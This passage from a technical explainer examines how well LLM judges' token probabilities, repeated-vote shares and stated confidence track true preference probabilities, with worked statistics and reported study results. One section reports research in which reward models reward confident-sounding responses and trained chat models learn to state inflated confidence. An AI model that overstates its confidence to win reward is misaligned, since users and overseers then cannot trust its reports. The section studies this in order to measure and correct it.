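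The first attempt asked for a single letter. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text. The other three verdict letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30, or less than 1 chance in 20 billion each. These probabilities mostly reflected the format of the answer.

The second attempt used the original prompt, which requires a reasoning field followed by a verdict field. This time the competing tokens were the verdict words, as Xu had intended. Across 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In the 57 responses where the judge chose a direction for a claim labelled as conflicting, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most probable tokens. Xu concludes that the reasoning field had already determined the verdict, and that the verdict token only repeated it.

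Those probabilities are also a poor guide to whether the model would give the same verdict on another run. Xu had run the same claims through the same model on a different hosting service, with identical prompts and greedy decoding. The verdicts differed on 62 of the 279 claims, or 22%. If the chance of getting the same verdict again had been 0.99998, even one difference would have been surprising. The two services may run the model differently, so the 22% does not measure sampling variation, but it does show that a verdict can change between runs even when its token probability is close to 1.

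A tiny probability for "conflicting" doesn't prove that the evidence looked one-sided to the judge, either. Xu separately asked judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had earlier chosen a direction, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. The test was unreliable for gpt-oss-120b, so there is no direct comparison with that model's token probabilities.

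The token readings come from one model that was labeling claims, not comparing responses. But the account requires only that the judge write its reasoning before its verdict, as most pairwise judges do. GPT-4o's spread of 0.002 after an explanation is consistent with it.

### Asking for the verdict first

An alternative is to make the judge answer before it reasons. With no reasoning trace to average over, the verdict-token probability at temperature 1 is the judge's implicit probability q, as long as A and B together receive nearly all of the probability. One pass of the model over the prompt then gives a number that would otherwise take many samples to estimate. However, this q can differ from the same model's q when it reasons first, and neither has to match p*.

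Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built a judge that uses this reading. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to give its first verdict immediately. The absolute margin between A and B serves as a confidence score. If the score is at least 5, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the judge writes a reflection and then gives a second verdict.

This design works only if the verdicts with the smallest margins are the most likely to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the original Qwen3-14B on a mixed collection of 80,000 preference pairs and on separate sets of coding and mathematics pairs. In all three, accuracy rose steadily with the margin, so the margin is a good way to rank verdicts by reliability.

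Ranking verdicts well is not the same as being calibrated. Consider a hypothetical judge with three equally large groups of verdicts:

| Margin | Verdict-token probability | Share of verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.85 |

Accuracy rises with the margin, so the margin ranks the groups perfectly. But the probabilities are too high in every group, and the ECE is 0.19. Multiplying every margin by ten would leave the ranking unchanged but push every probability above 0.9999. A system that only selects pairs for review can ignore this overconfidence because it needs only a working threshold, but the overconfidence does matter if 0.95 is to be used as a training label.

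*CAMEL* reports accuracy in its main results, but no ECE or Brier score. Its default threshold is a margin of 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993, so the system triggers a reflection even when the judge gives its first verdict a probability of 0.99. If these probabilities were calibrated, verdicts just below the threshold would be wrong less than 1% of the time, and reflection would rarely be worthwhile. The threshold is only a hint of overconfidence, because the best setting also depends on how much compute the reflections take.

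The meaning of a given margin can also change during training. Zhu and colleagues found that margins became smaller after they trained the judge, although its immediate verdicts became more accurate on average. A margin of 5 may therefore correspond to different error rates before and after training.

### When the judge does not open with a verdict

Reading the probability from the first token assumes that the judge will start its answer with the verdict. Villuri and colleagues tested this with five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt ended with an instruction to answer with exactly one character, and they checked whether the most probable first token was one of the two verdicts in both presentation orders. On JudgeBench, with X and Y as the labels, the three Qwen3 judges failed this check on 12%, 34% and 49% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini failed it on less than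 3%.

The failure rate depended on details that evaluators might not think to report. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 49% to 32%. On LLMBar, a test set of shorter instruction-following comparisons, the same model always opened with a verdict.

Normalisation hides these failures. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.03 and B 0.01, and gives the other 0.96 to words that would begin an explanation. The normalised probability of A is 0.75, the same as it was when A had 0.60 and B had 0.20. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted answers, has the same effect because it produces a verdict even when the model gives most of its probability to other tokens.

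To find out what such forced readings measure, Villuri and colleagues compared the more probable of the two verdict tokens at the first position with the verdict the judge reached when it could write out its answer. The judge could write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if the first attempt produced no verdict. They pooled 924 pairs on which the judge had not opened with a verdict in both orders. Swapping the responses changed the forced preference on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. In 827 of the 829 pairs on which the forced preference changed, it favoured whichever response came first.

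Averaging over both orders would remove much of this bias and move the readings closer to 0.5, which is reasonable here because the judges' accuracy on these pairs was close to chance under either method. In a reading from only one order, the effect of a response's position would look like a preference for that response.

An accuracy test could easily miss the problem. In seven of the ten combinations of judge, test set and labels, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between forced and written verdicts. If the better response is equally likely to be in either position, a judge that guesses at random and one that always picks the first response will both be right about half the time.

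Even a judge that opens with a verdict may change it later. Villuri and colleagues let four judges continue writing on 300 pairs each where the first token was a verdict. Llama never changed its verdict, while Qwen3-4B did on 15 (5.5%) of the 271 pairs where its final verdict could be identified. Villuri and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how often a judge opens with a verdict, which requires one pass per prompt and no human labels.

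The pooled comparison uses only Qwen3 models, because the other two judges almost always opened with a verdict. A judge trained to begin with A or B, like the one in *CAMEL*, should have less trouble with the format, but its probabilities could still be miscalibrated.

### What each reading gives up

A developer can therefore read the judge's distribution from the verdict token only if the judge skips reasoning, because after reasoning the distribution is spread over other traces the judge could have written but didn't. Skipping reasoning lowers accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, always adding a reflection raised accuracy from 90.5% to 92.8% on RewardBench, from 65.2% to 71.6% on JudgeBench, and from 74.8% to 84.2% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors without being distracted by style.

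How much accuracy a judge loses by answering immediately also depends on how developers trained it. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model only to produce the correct verdict, reflection improved its average accuracy by just 0.4 points. After reinforcement learning on verdicts, the gain was 3.5 points. The first judge therefore loses very little accuracy by answering immediately. If a judge can use its reasoning to check a proof or find a bug, the immediate probability includes uncertainty that a few more lines of work would remove.

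A system that reflects only on doubtful pairs still has to choose between reasoning and a readable probability for each pair. When the margin is large, its final probability comes from a judge that has not reasoned. If the margin is small, the system reflects before giving its final verdict, so the verdict token's probability applies only to that one trace. The judge's preference distribution therefore can't be read from the token on the closest pairs, where a probability would be most useful.

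## What does the share of votes over repeated samples measure?

A developer can run the judge several times on the same pair and count its verdicts, instead of reading the probability from one verdict token. If seven of ten traces end in A, the vote share for A is 0.7.

Each run returns A with probability q, the judge's implicit probability, so the expected vote share for A over N runs is q for any N. The vote share is therefore an unbiased estimate of q. More votes make this estimate more precise but don't change how far q is from the target probability p*.

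### Sampling error

The standard error measures how far the vote share typically falls from q:

standard error = √(q(1 − q) / N)

With q = 0.7 and N = 10, the standard error of the vote share is 0.145. A would get five votes or fewer in 15% of such sets of ten runs. The error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

| Votes (N) | Standard error if q = 0.7 | 95% lower bound on q if every vote is for A |
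|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.084 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.97 |

The last column shows that a unanimous vote only loosely bounds q. A judge with q = 0.74 returns A ten times in a row in about 5% of attempts, so ten unanimous votes for A show only that q is above 0.74, with 95% confidence. Unanimous votes can be very common. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that all samples chose the same side in 78% of groups during its judge's training.

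The first few votes bring most of the improvement in the Brier score. If q and p* are both 0.7, the expected score is 0.42 with one vote, 0.231 with ten, and 0.212 with a hundred, close to the minimum of 0.21.

Sampling error also makes vote shares too extreme, even for a judge whose q always equals p*. Suppose all values of q are equally common across the pairs. Among the pairs where A wins all ten votes, the average q is 11/12, or 0.92, but the vote share is 1. Over all pairs, the vote share's ECE would be 0.045 with ten votes and 0.016 with thirty. If k of the N votes are for A, reporting (k + 1) / (N + 2) instead of k/N would remove the error under this assumption. Real judges have other distributions of q, so the right adjustment has to come from data.

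### Vote share, winning share and reliability

Many studies report the winning response's share of the votes instead of the share for a particular response. If A gets three of ten votes, A's vote share is 0.3 and the winning share is B's 0.7.

The winning response's share of the votes can't fall below 0.5, so when a judge has no preference (q = 0.5), chance can only push it upwards. Its expected value is then 0.62 at N = 10, and one side gets at least seven votes in 34% of cases. The expected value is 0.75 with three votes and still 0.54 with a hundred. The vote share for A doesn't have this bias, because chance raises it on some pairs and lowers it on others, and these errors tend to balance out. Evaluators can avoid the bias by deciding which response's share to report before they count the votes.

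Both shares differ from the reliability of the majority verdict, which can mean the chance that a new set of votes would produce the same winner. With q = 0.7, A wins the majority 92% of the time with eleven votes and almost always with 101. The judge's preference is 0.7 in both cases, so it would be a mistake to report 0.92 as the probability that people prefer A. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict as a training label also loses the difference between a 6–5 vote and an 11–0 vote.

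Yagubyan measured this kind of reliability in his experiment with 50 votes per task by drawing smaller sets of votes and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. On average, it took eleven votes to reach a 95% chance of a match, and fifteen on the least stable tasks. These figures show how many votes it takes to find out what the judge usually answers.

Reliability can also mean the chance that the majority verdict is correct, which we can learn only by checking verdicts against labels. Among pairs with a winning share of 0.7, the majority might be right 55% of the time for one judge and 95% for another.

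### The error that more votes cannot remove

Suppose one of two proofs contains a division by zero, and in 98% of its traces the judge overlooks the error and prefers that proof. Ten votes would probably be unanimous and wrong. A thousand votes would estimate q = 0.98 precisely, but the other proof would still be correct.

The same can happen with a matter of taste. Suppose people are evenly split between the two birthday messages, but the judge chooses the warm one in 95% of its traces. With ten votes, sampling error adds 0.005 to the expected Brier score, while the gap between q and p* adds 0.2025, over forty times as much.

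Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured the gap for models answering questions rather than comparing responses. In a graduate course, 53 participants each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models at a temperature of 1. One set of questions came from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with four-option questions. Ding used the share of the samples that gave the most common answer as the confidence score, and compared it with whether that answer was correct.

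On GPQA, the ECE of the winning share ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 across models and prompts. The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the worst calibrated. Its winning share averaged 0.89, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. The winning share was at least 0.8 on 77% of its results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The standard error of a share based on 50 samples is at most 0.07, so sampling error can't explain a gap this large.

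The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated part of the experiment on 48 questions with one prompt and fixed versions, and GPT-4.1 again had an ECE of 0.41. These are older models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. A higher winning share still went with higher accuracy for every model and prompt, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 across the science questions and a set of competition mathematics problems.

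*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports a similar problem with financial questions. The researchers varied how each question was presented and measured how consistently two families of models answered. Of all the incorrect answers, 60% came from questions with consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Most consistent answers may still have been right, because the 60% is a share of the errors and not of the consistent answers. But a rule that sends only inconsistent answers to a human would miss more than half of the errors.

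A judge's order effects also recur across repeated samples. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares how often judges repeat a verdict with how often they change it when the two responses are swapped. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same agreement between repeated runs, 0.979 and 0.974 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Swapping the responses changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and 2.2% of Claude's. With votes collected in only one order, the two judges would have looked about equally dependable.

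### Why repeated votes are not independent witnesses

If ten people check a proof separately and all find it correct, their agreement is good evidence, because it's unlikely that all ten missed the same error. Agreement among ten runs of one judge is much weaker evidence. For a given pair, the runs are independent draws from q, so the standard error formula holds. But they all use the same model and prompt, so whatever leads one run to overlook an error will probably affect the others.

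Suppose a judge is right on 70% of pairs. If the chance of a correct verdict were 0.7 on every pair, the majority of five votes would be right 84% of the time. At the other extreme, if the judge were always right on 70% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest, the majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single vote.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes by sampling them repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 and estimating the error correlation ρ. It is 0 when a vote is equally likely to be correct on every pair, and 1 when the votes on each pair are all right or all wrong. On LLMBar, ρ ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 for four Qwen3 judges and from 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges.

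They then predicted the accuracy of majority votes with a beta-binomial model. It assumes that each pair has its own chance of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters

α = a × s and β = (1 − a) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here a is the accuracy of a single vote. When ρ is high, s is small and the distribution concentrates near 0 and 1. For a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, the model predicts that the majority of five votes will be right 71% of the time, compared with 84% if errors were independent. On LLMBar, the median error in predicted accuracy was 7.8 percentage points when assuming independence and 0.8 with the beta-binomial model. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

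A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, ten votes from one judge give as much evidence about which response is better as 1.05 independent votes. Even a million votes would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.95, which is also about 1.05. With ρ = 0.7, ten votes are equivalent to 1.4. The ten votes still count as ten independent votes when used to estimate q.

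Using different judges helps, but less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine judges from seven model families and reports that the judges made many of the same errors on ChaosNLI. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies.

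Voting also offers less protection against errors in pairwise judging than in open-ended mathematics. When a model solves an open-ended problem, its wrong answers can differ, so the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. When a judge must choose A or B, all of its wrong votes go to the same response, so the correct response needs more than half of the votes to win.

Reasoning weakens the safeguard even where it exists. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers to the same questions with reasoning mode on and off. It drew eight answers per question and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For the 32B model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, they matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. Reasoning made the models more accurate overall, but it raised the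 rate of matching wrong answers in all ten comparisons, across five test sets and two model sizes. The rate also rose when the analysis included only questions that the model often got wrong in both modes.

### There is a different q for every setting

We have written q as if it had a single value for each pair, but it also depends on the temperature and the wording of the prompt. For a judge that answers without reasoning, sampling divides the log-odds of the verdict by the temperature. If the judge chooses A with probability 0.7 at a temperature of 1, it chooses A with probability 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and always chooses A at zero.

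When the judge reasons first, changing the temperature can reverse its preference. For the judge of the birthday messages, q was 0.42 at a temperature of 1. If its three traces differ only in their first word, q rises to 0.46 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.62 at 0.2. Each value correctly describes the judge at one temperature, but nothing about the judge makes any of them the natural estimate of the share of people who prefer A.

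In practice the effect may be small. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports how often two Qwen3 judges gave inconsistent judgments when the responses swapped places. On the harder test set, the smaller judge's rate was 37.9% at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9, and the larger judge's rose only from 40.5% to 41.5%. However, this rate measures order effects, and q could change on individual pairs without changing the overall rate.

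The wording of the prompt can matter more. Yagubyan reworded his prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten tasks with two judges, collecting 20 votes each time. The majority verdict changed in 25% of cases, which is hard to attribute to the responses because only the judge's instructions had changed.

The rule for extracting a verdict from a judge's answer affects the vote share. In one pilot study, Ayyagari could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, and he later made the judges use a fixed output format. If a judge more often fails to finish when its reasoning favours B, the remaining votes will overstate its preference for A.

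The share of votes is even more sensitive to the prompt when the judge can declare a tie. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) used three versions of a prompt to ask three models to compare 336 pairs of translations from Chinese that human raters had judged equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash declared a tie in 12.4% of its judgments with one version, 21.3% with another and 37.6% with the third. DeepSeek-V3.1's tie rate varied less, from 28.9% to 32.6%.

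Removing the option to declare a tie made Gemini favor the first translation more strongly. When it had to choose a winner, it chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. When it could declare a tie, the counts were 220 and 199, so many of the forced choices had reflected only the order.

When a judge can declare ties, evaluators also have to decide how to count them in the vote share. If twelve runs produce four votes for A, two for B and six ties, A's share is 33% if ties count as votes for neither side, 67% if they are excluded, and 58% if each counts as half a vote for A.

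### Fitting a model to the vote counts

Dadkhahi and colleagues, who work at Google, use human labels to learn what a set of counts means. They work with the counts alone, because weighting the votes by the model's own probabilities added little. Their method summarises the counts in two features:

s = ½ log((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

t = log((ties + 1) / (N + 1))

The feature s measures the lead of A over B, and t increases with the share of ties. Adding 1 to each count keeps the logarithms finite when a count is zero. A Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to allow ties, then gives the three probabilities:

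P(A) = e^u / Z, P(B) = e^(−u) / Z, P(tie) = e^η / Z

where u = βs, η = η₀ + γt, and Z is the sum of the three numerators. The labels determine β, η₀ and γ. A large β means that a small lead is strong evidence, while η₀ sets how common ties are overall and γ how much the judge's own tie votes count.

The researchers fit the parameters on about 5% of each dataset, typically 50 to 100 labelled pairs. They put the outcomes in the order B, tie, A and minimise the discrete ranked probability score. For each pair, this score adds the squared error in P(B) to the squared error in P(B) + P(tie). It is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but it penalises confusing A with B more than confusing A with a tie.

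The same votes can lead to very different probabilities after fitting. Suppose A gets nine votes out of twelve, B gets three and there are no ties. Using the average parameters reported for two of the datasets, the formula gives:

| Dataset | P(A) | P(tie) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

About half of the mathematics pairs are ties by construction, because both responses are acceptable or both are unacceptable. The judge often picks a winner anyway, so under the fitted model, a 9–3 vote is weak evidence that one response is better. Interpreting a vote share of 0.75 requires labels from the same kind of data.

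The final decision minimises the expected absolute error, with B, a tie and A coded as −1, 0 and 1. In effect, the method names a winner only if that response has a probability above 0.5, and otherwise declares a tie. The researchers compared this with majority voting on two translation datasets and six tasks from RewardBench 2, using a temperature of 0.5 and drawing half of the votes in each order. These are the mean absolute errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash on five of the eight datasets, where lower is better:

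| Dataset | Fitted, N = 4 | Fitted, N = 12 | Majority, N = 4 | Majority, N = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.671 | 0.648 |
| Chinese–English translation | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.549 | 0.527 |
| Factuality | 0.487 | 0.451 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Mathematics | 0.306 | 0.285 | 0.360 | 0.384 |
| Safety | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.373 | 0.402 |

The fitted method had the lowest error on all eight datasets, and its error was always lower with twelve votes than with four. Majority voting improved with more votes on the translation data but got worse on all six RewardBench 2 tasks. On the factuality pairs, 53% of which are ties, it produced a tie only about 6% of the time, and more votes can't correct a judge that almost always picks a winner. On Chinese–English translation, majority voting produced too many ties, about 49% of pairs compared with 18% in the human labels.

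The comparison favours the fitted method because it uses labels and majority voting does not. The researchers also gave a judge the same labelled pairs as examples in its prompt, and the fitted method also beat this judge on the task where they show the comparison. Just 20 labels were enough to beat majority voting comfortably on the two datasets they highlight. But the fitted parameters did not always transfer. For example, those fitted on the factuality task worked poorly on the other RewardBench 2 tasks.

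The mean absolute error in these results depends only on which label the method chooses, so a probability of 0.55 for A counts the same as one of 0.95. Fitting with a strictly proper score encourages calibrated probabilities, but a model with three parameters may be too simple to produce them. The study reports no ECE or Brier score, so it does not by itself establish that the fitted probabilities are calibrated.

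### When votes are calibrated, and what they cost

Some judges produce fairly well calibrated votes without any training for calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with ten votes per pair, the winning share had an ECE of 0.065 for a 32B Qwen judge on the human votes in PPE, but 0.310 for the 8B version of J1 on the same data. Evaluators therefore can't assume that another judge's q will be close to the observed frequencies.

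Voting can improve decisions even when the vote share is not calibrated. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority verdict of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than a single run on average. Turning off sampling lowered accuracy for both models tested. A developer who only needs a somewhat better verdict may therefore find a few votes worthwhile.

Estimating a probability takes more votes. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 votes and several temperatures, and got their best results with ten votes at a temperature of 0.7. Dadkhahi and colleagues saw little improvement beyond twelve votes on most tasks, and Li and colleagues gained little by going from 10 samples to 30. A reasoning judge must generate a complete new trace for each vote, so ten votes on each of the 22,000 pairs used to train J1 would take 220,000 traces. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at q =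 0.7 would take 84 votes per pair, or about 1.8 million traces.

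## What does a judge's stated confidence measure?

Many evaluators ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, because collecting ten votes per pair requires generating ten full reasoning traces. The judge ends its answer with something like "Response A is better. Confidence: 85%". This takes one call and works with models whose providers hide token probabilities.

A judge samples a stated confidence, such as 85, the same way it samples any other text, from probabilities that depend on everything already in its context. If it has already written a reasoning trace z and a verdict v for an input x, its stated confidence c is a draw from P(c | x, z, v). Another run could produce a different trace, verdict and number.

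The model also has no direct access to q, the chance that it would choose A across all its possible traces. A single run generates only one trace, so the model can't count how many others would have ended in A. It may have learned during training which kinds of pairs are hard, and its stated confidence may then follow q to some extent, but the two need not match. *Dist2ill* (2025) defines a model's internal answer distribution by the same average over traces, and uses further training to make it available in one pass.

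Suppose 70% of a judge's traces favor A and 30% favor B, and the judge always states 90% confidence in its verdict. Its average probability for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, close to q = 0.7, but every individual report is 0.9 or 0.1. If 70% of people prefer A, one report has an expected Brier score of 0.346. That is better than the 0.42 for a bare verdict, scored as a probability of 1 or 0, but worse than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5.

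### Three questions that prompts mix up

Evaluators ask for confidence in at least three ways, and the correct answers can differ. Suppose response A is a fluent but wrong proof, response B is a correct one, and 80% of casual users prefer A. The judge finds the error and chooses B. These three answers are then consistent with each other:

| Question | What the answer should match | Answer |
|---|---|---|
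| How sure are you of your verdict? | The chance that the verdict is correct | 0.95 |
| What is the probability that A is better? | The chance that A is the right response | 0.05 |
| What share of people would prefer A? | The share of a named population preferring A | 0.80 |

When one response is objectively right, the first two questions differ only in which response the number refers to. For a matter of taste, both are ambiguous. If 70% of people prefer A and the judge estimates this share correctly, it could give 0.7 as the chance that a random person agrees with its verdict, or nearly 1 as the chance that the majority does. Only the third question is directly about a preference share.

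*SelfReflect* (2025) points out that confidence scores usually cover only one answer in a model's distribution. This is a problem when the judge can declare a tie, because a 60% confidence in A doesn't show how the remaining 40% is divided between B and a tie.

### The early evidence from question answering

Interest in stated confidence grew after *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested it on five chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The paper compared the models' stated confidence with their conditional probabilities. Several providers didn't release token probabilities, so the paper used a vote share to estimate the conditional probabilities. It sampled ten answers per question and took the share that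 gave the most common answer.

These are the ECE values for GPT-4:

| Confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

In the last row, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable one. They took the idea from psychology, where considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence. A pairwise judge is already given both alternatives, so the method may help it less.

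Stated confidence was not always better calibrated than sampling. Claude 1's stated confidence in a single guess had a higher ECE than its samples did on both SciQ and TruthfulQA. Calibration also depended on when the model stated its confidence. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.131 when it made a single guess and stated its confidence in a second turn, compared with 0.068 when it gave both together. ECE was also higher with a separate turn on the other two datasets. Judges that write a verdict first and rate it afterwards may have the same problem, although the experiment used factual questions and models that are now old.

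### Why chat models state high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that policies learn to state inflated confidence because they are trained on scores from reward models, which favor responses that express high confidence whether or not the responses are good.

To test the first part, they added random confidence scores to the responses in RewardBench, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They tested ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a chat model that was trained directly on preference pairs and can also score responses. In two of the comparisons, the responses were identical except for the confidence score.

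| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better against worse response, no scores added: chose the better | 92% | 75% |
| Better response with a high or low score: chose the high score | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response with a high or low score: chose the high score | 87% | 59% |
| Better response with a low score against worse with a high score: chose the better | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM preferred the high confidence score by 2,884 to 89 on the better responses and by 2,598 to 374 on the worse ones. A model that rewarded well-placed confidence would have preferred the low score on the worse responses. The added score also reversed many of ArmoRM's choices between different responses. Tulu 2 DPO had a much weaker form of the same bias.

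Leng and colleagues compared two chat models with their versions from before preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the earlier versions' stated confidence scores covered a wider range, while the trained versions' scores were mostly near the top of the scale.

Higher stated confidence did not always mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, degraded calibration, but across their two models, two prompting styles and six datasets, ECE rose in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13. Accuracy often rose as well, which can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, when Llama 3 8B was prompted to reason through grade-school mathematics problems, PPO raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and reduced its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence equals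 accuracy plus ECE and would have risen from 0.985 to 0.996, so the fall in ECE would have come from higher accuracy.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the reward model is partly responsible. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model to reward high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. They then trained policies with either the original or the adjusted reward model, using the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. The policies trained with the adjusted model had a lower ECE in all 24 comparisons.

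Developers usually build judges from chat models trained this way, so a judge may have learned the same habit. The experiments don't show this directly, because the policies rated their own answers rather than comparing two responses.

### From answering questions to judging pairs

The advantage that Tian and colleagues found largely disappears in an early test on preference pairs. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked three judges to compare chat responses from AlpacaEval and summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR. They checked each judge's stated confidence, and the probability it gave to its preferred label, against how often its verdict agreed with the majority of human annotators.

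| Judge and dataset | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, label probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.215 | 0.217 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, TL;DR | 0.194 | 0.196 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, TL;DR | 0.211 | 0.228 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | 0.414 | 0.374 |
| Mistral 7B, TL;DR | 0.335 | 0.306 |

Both methods were overconfident. Majority labels can't explain this, because a judge that reported the true vote shares would look underconfident when scored against them. The judges would probably look even more overconfident if scored against the vote of one randomly chosen person, because when a verdict is usually right, individuals agree with it less often than majorities do. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports that judges' confidence substantially overstates how often they are correct.

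### The test on 490 pairs

A newer test favours stated probabilities. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared two ways of getting a probability from a judge on 490 pairs. The appendix with the results doesn't name the judge, but according to the main text, the pairwise experiments used the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

For the stated probability, Landesberg asked the judge how likely response A was to be better than response B, and told it to reply with only a number between 0 and 1. This is the second of the three questions above, and the judge did not have to give a verdict first. For the token probability, he had the judge answer A or B, and he read the probabilities of the two letters at temperature 1. He then sorted each set of probabilities into five bins and compared the average probability for A in each bin with how often A won.

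| Bin | Stated: average | Stated: A won | Token: average | Token: A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

Across the five bins, the gap between A's predicted probability and its actual win rate averaged 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Where the token probabilities for A averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time.

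The stated probabilities were still far from calibrated. In the fourth bin, the judge gave A an average probability of 0.69, but A won only 46% of the time, so a developer who followed the judge there would be wrong more often than right. A also won less often in that bin than in the one below, where the judge had given it an average probability of 0.43.

The mean gaps weight every bin equally, whereas ECE weights each bin by the number of pairs in it. Landesberg doesn't report the bin sizes, so the ECE is unknown. If 60% of the pairs were in the fourth bin and 10% in each of the others, the ECE of the stated probabilities would be 0.18, compared with a mean gap of 0.12. If most of the pairs were in the first bin, the ECE could be close to 0.05.

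The ranking of the two methods is probably still sound. Landesberg notes that most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37. If more than about two-thirds of the token probabilities were in these two bins, their ECE would be above 0.23, the highest ECE the stated probabilities could have given their own gaps.

The reliability of each figure also depends on the number of pairs in its bin. If the pairs were split evenly among the five bins, the fourth would hold 98. The observed 46% would then have a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the gap of 23 points would be hard to attribute to chance. With 20 pairs, the standard error would be 11 points. The apparent reversal between the third and fourth bins is only 7 points, so it could be due to chance even with 98 pairs in each.

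The difference may come from the answer format, because a judge that can reply only A or B has to pick a side and can't answer 0.6. Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability forces the judge to deliberate about its uncertainty, but the judge had to answer with a number alone, so the test doesn't show this.

The outcome in this test comes from quality scores supplied with the dataset, not from a vote share or a checkable fact. Landesberg took these scores as given and describes them as proxies for true quality, so some of the measured error may come from errors in the labels.

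### Prompts that reduce saturation

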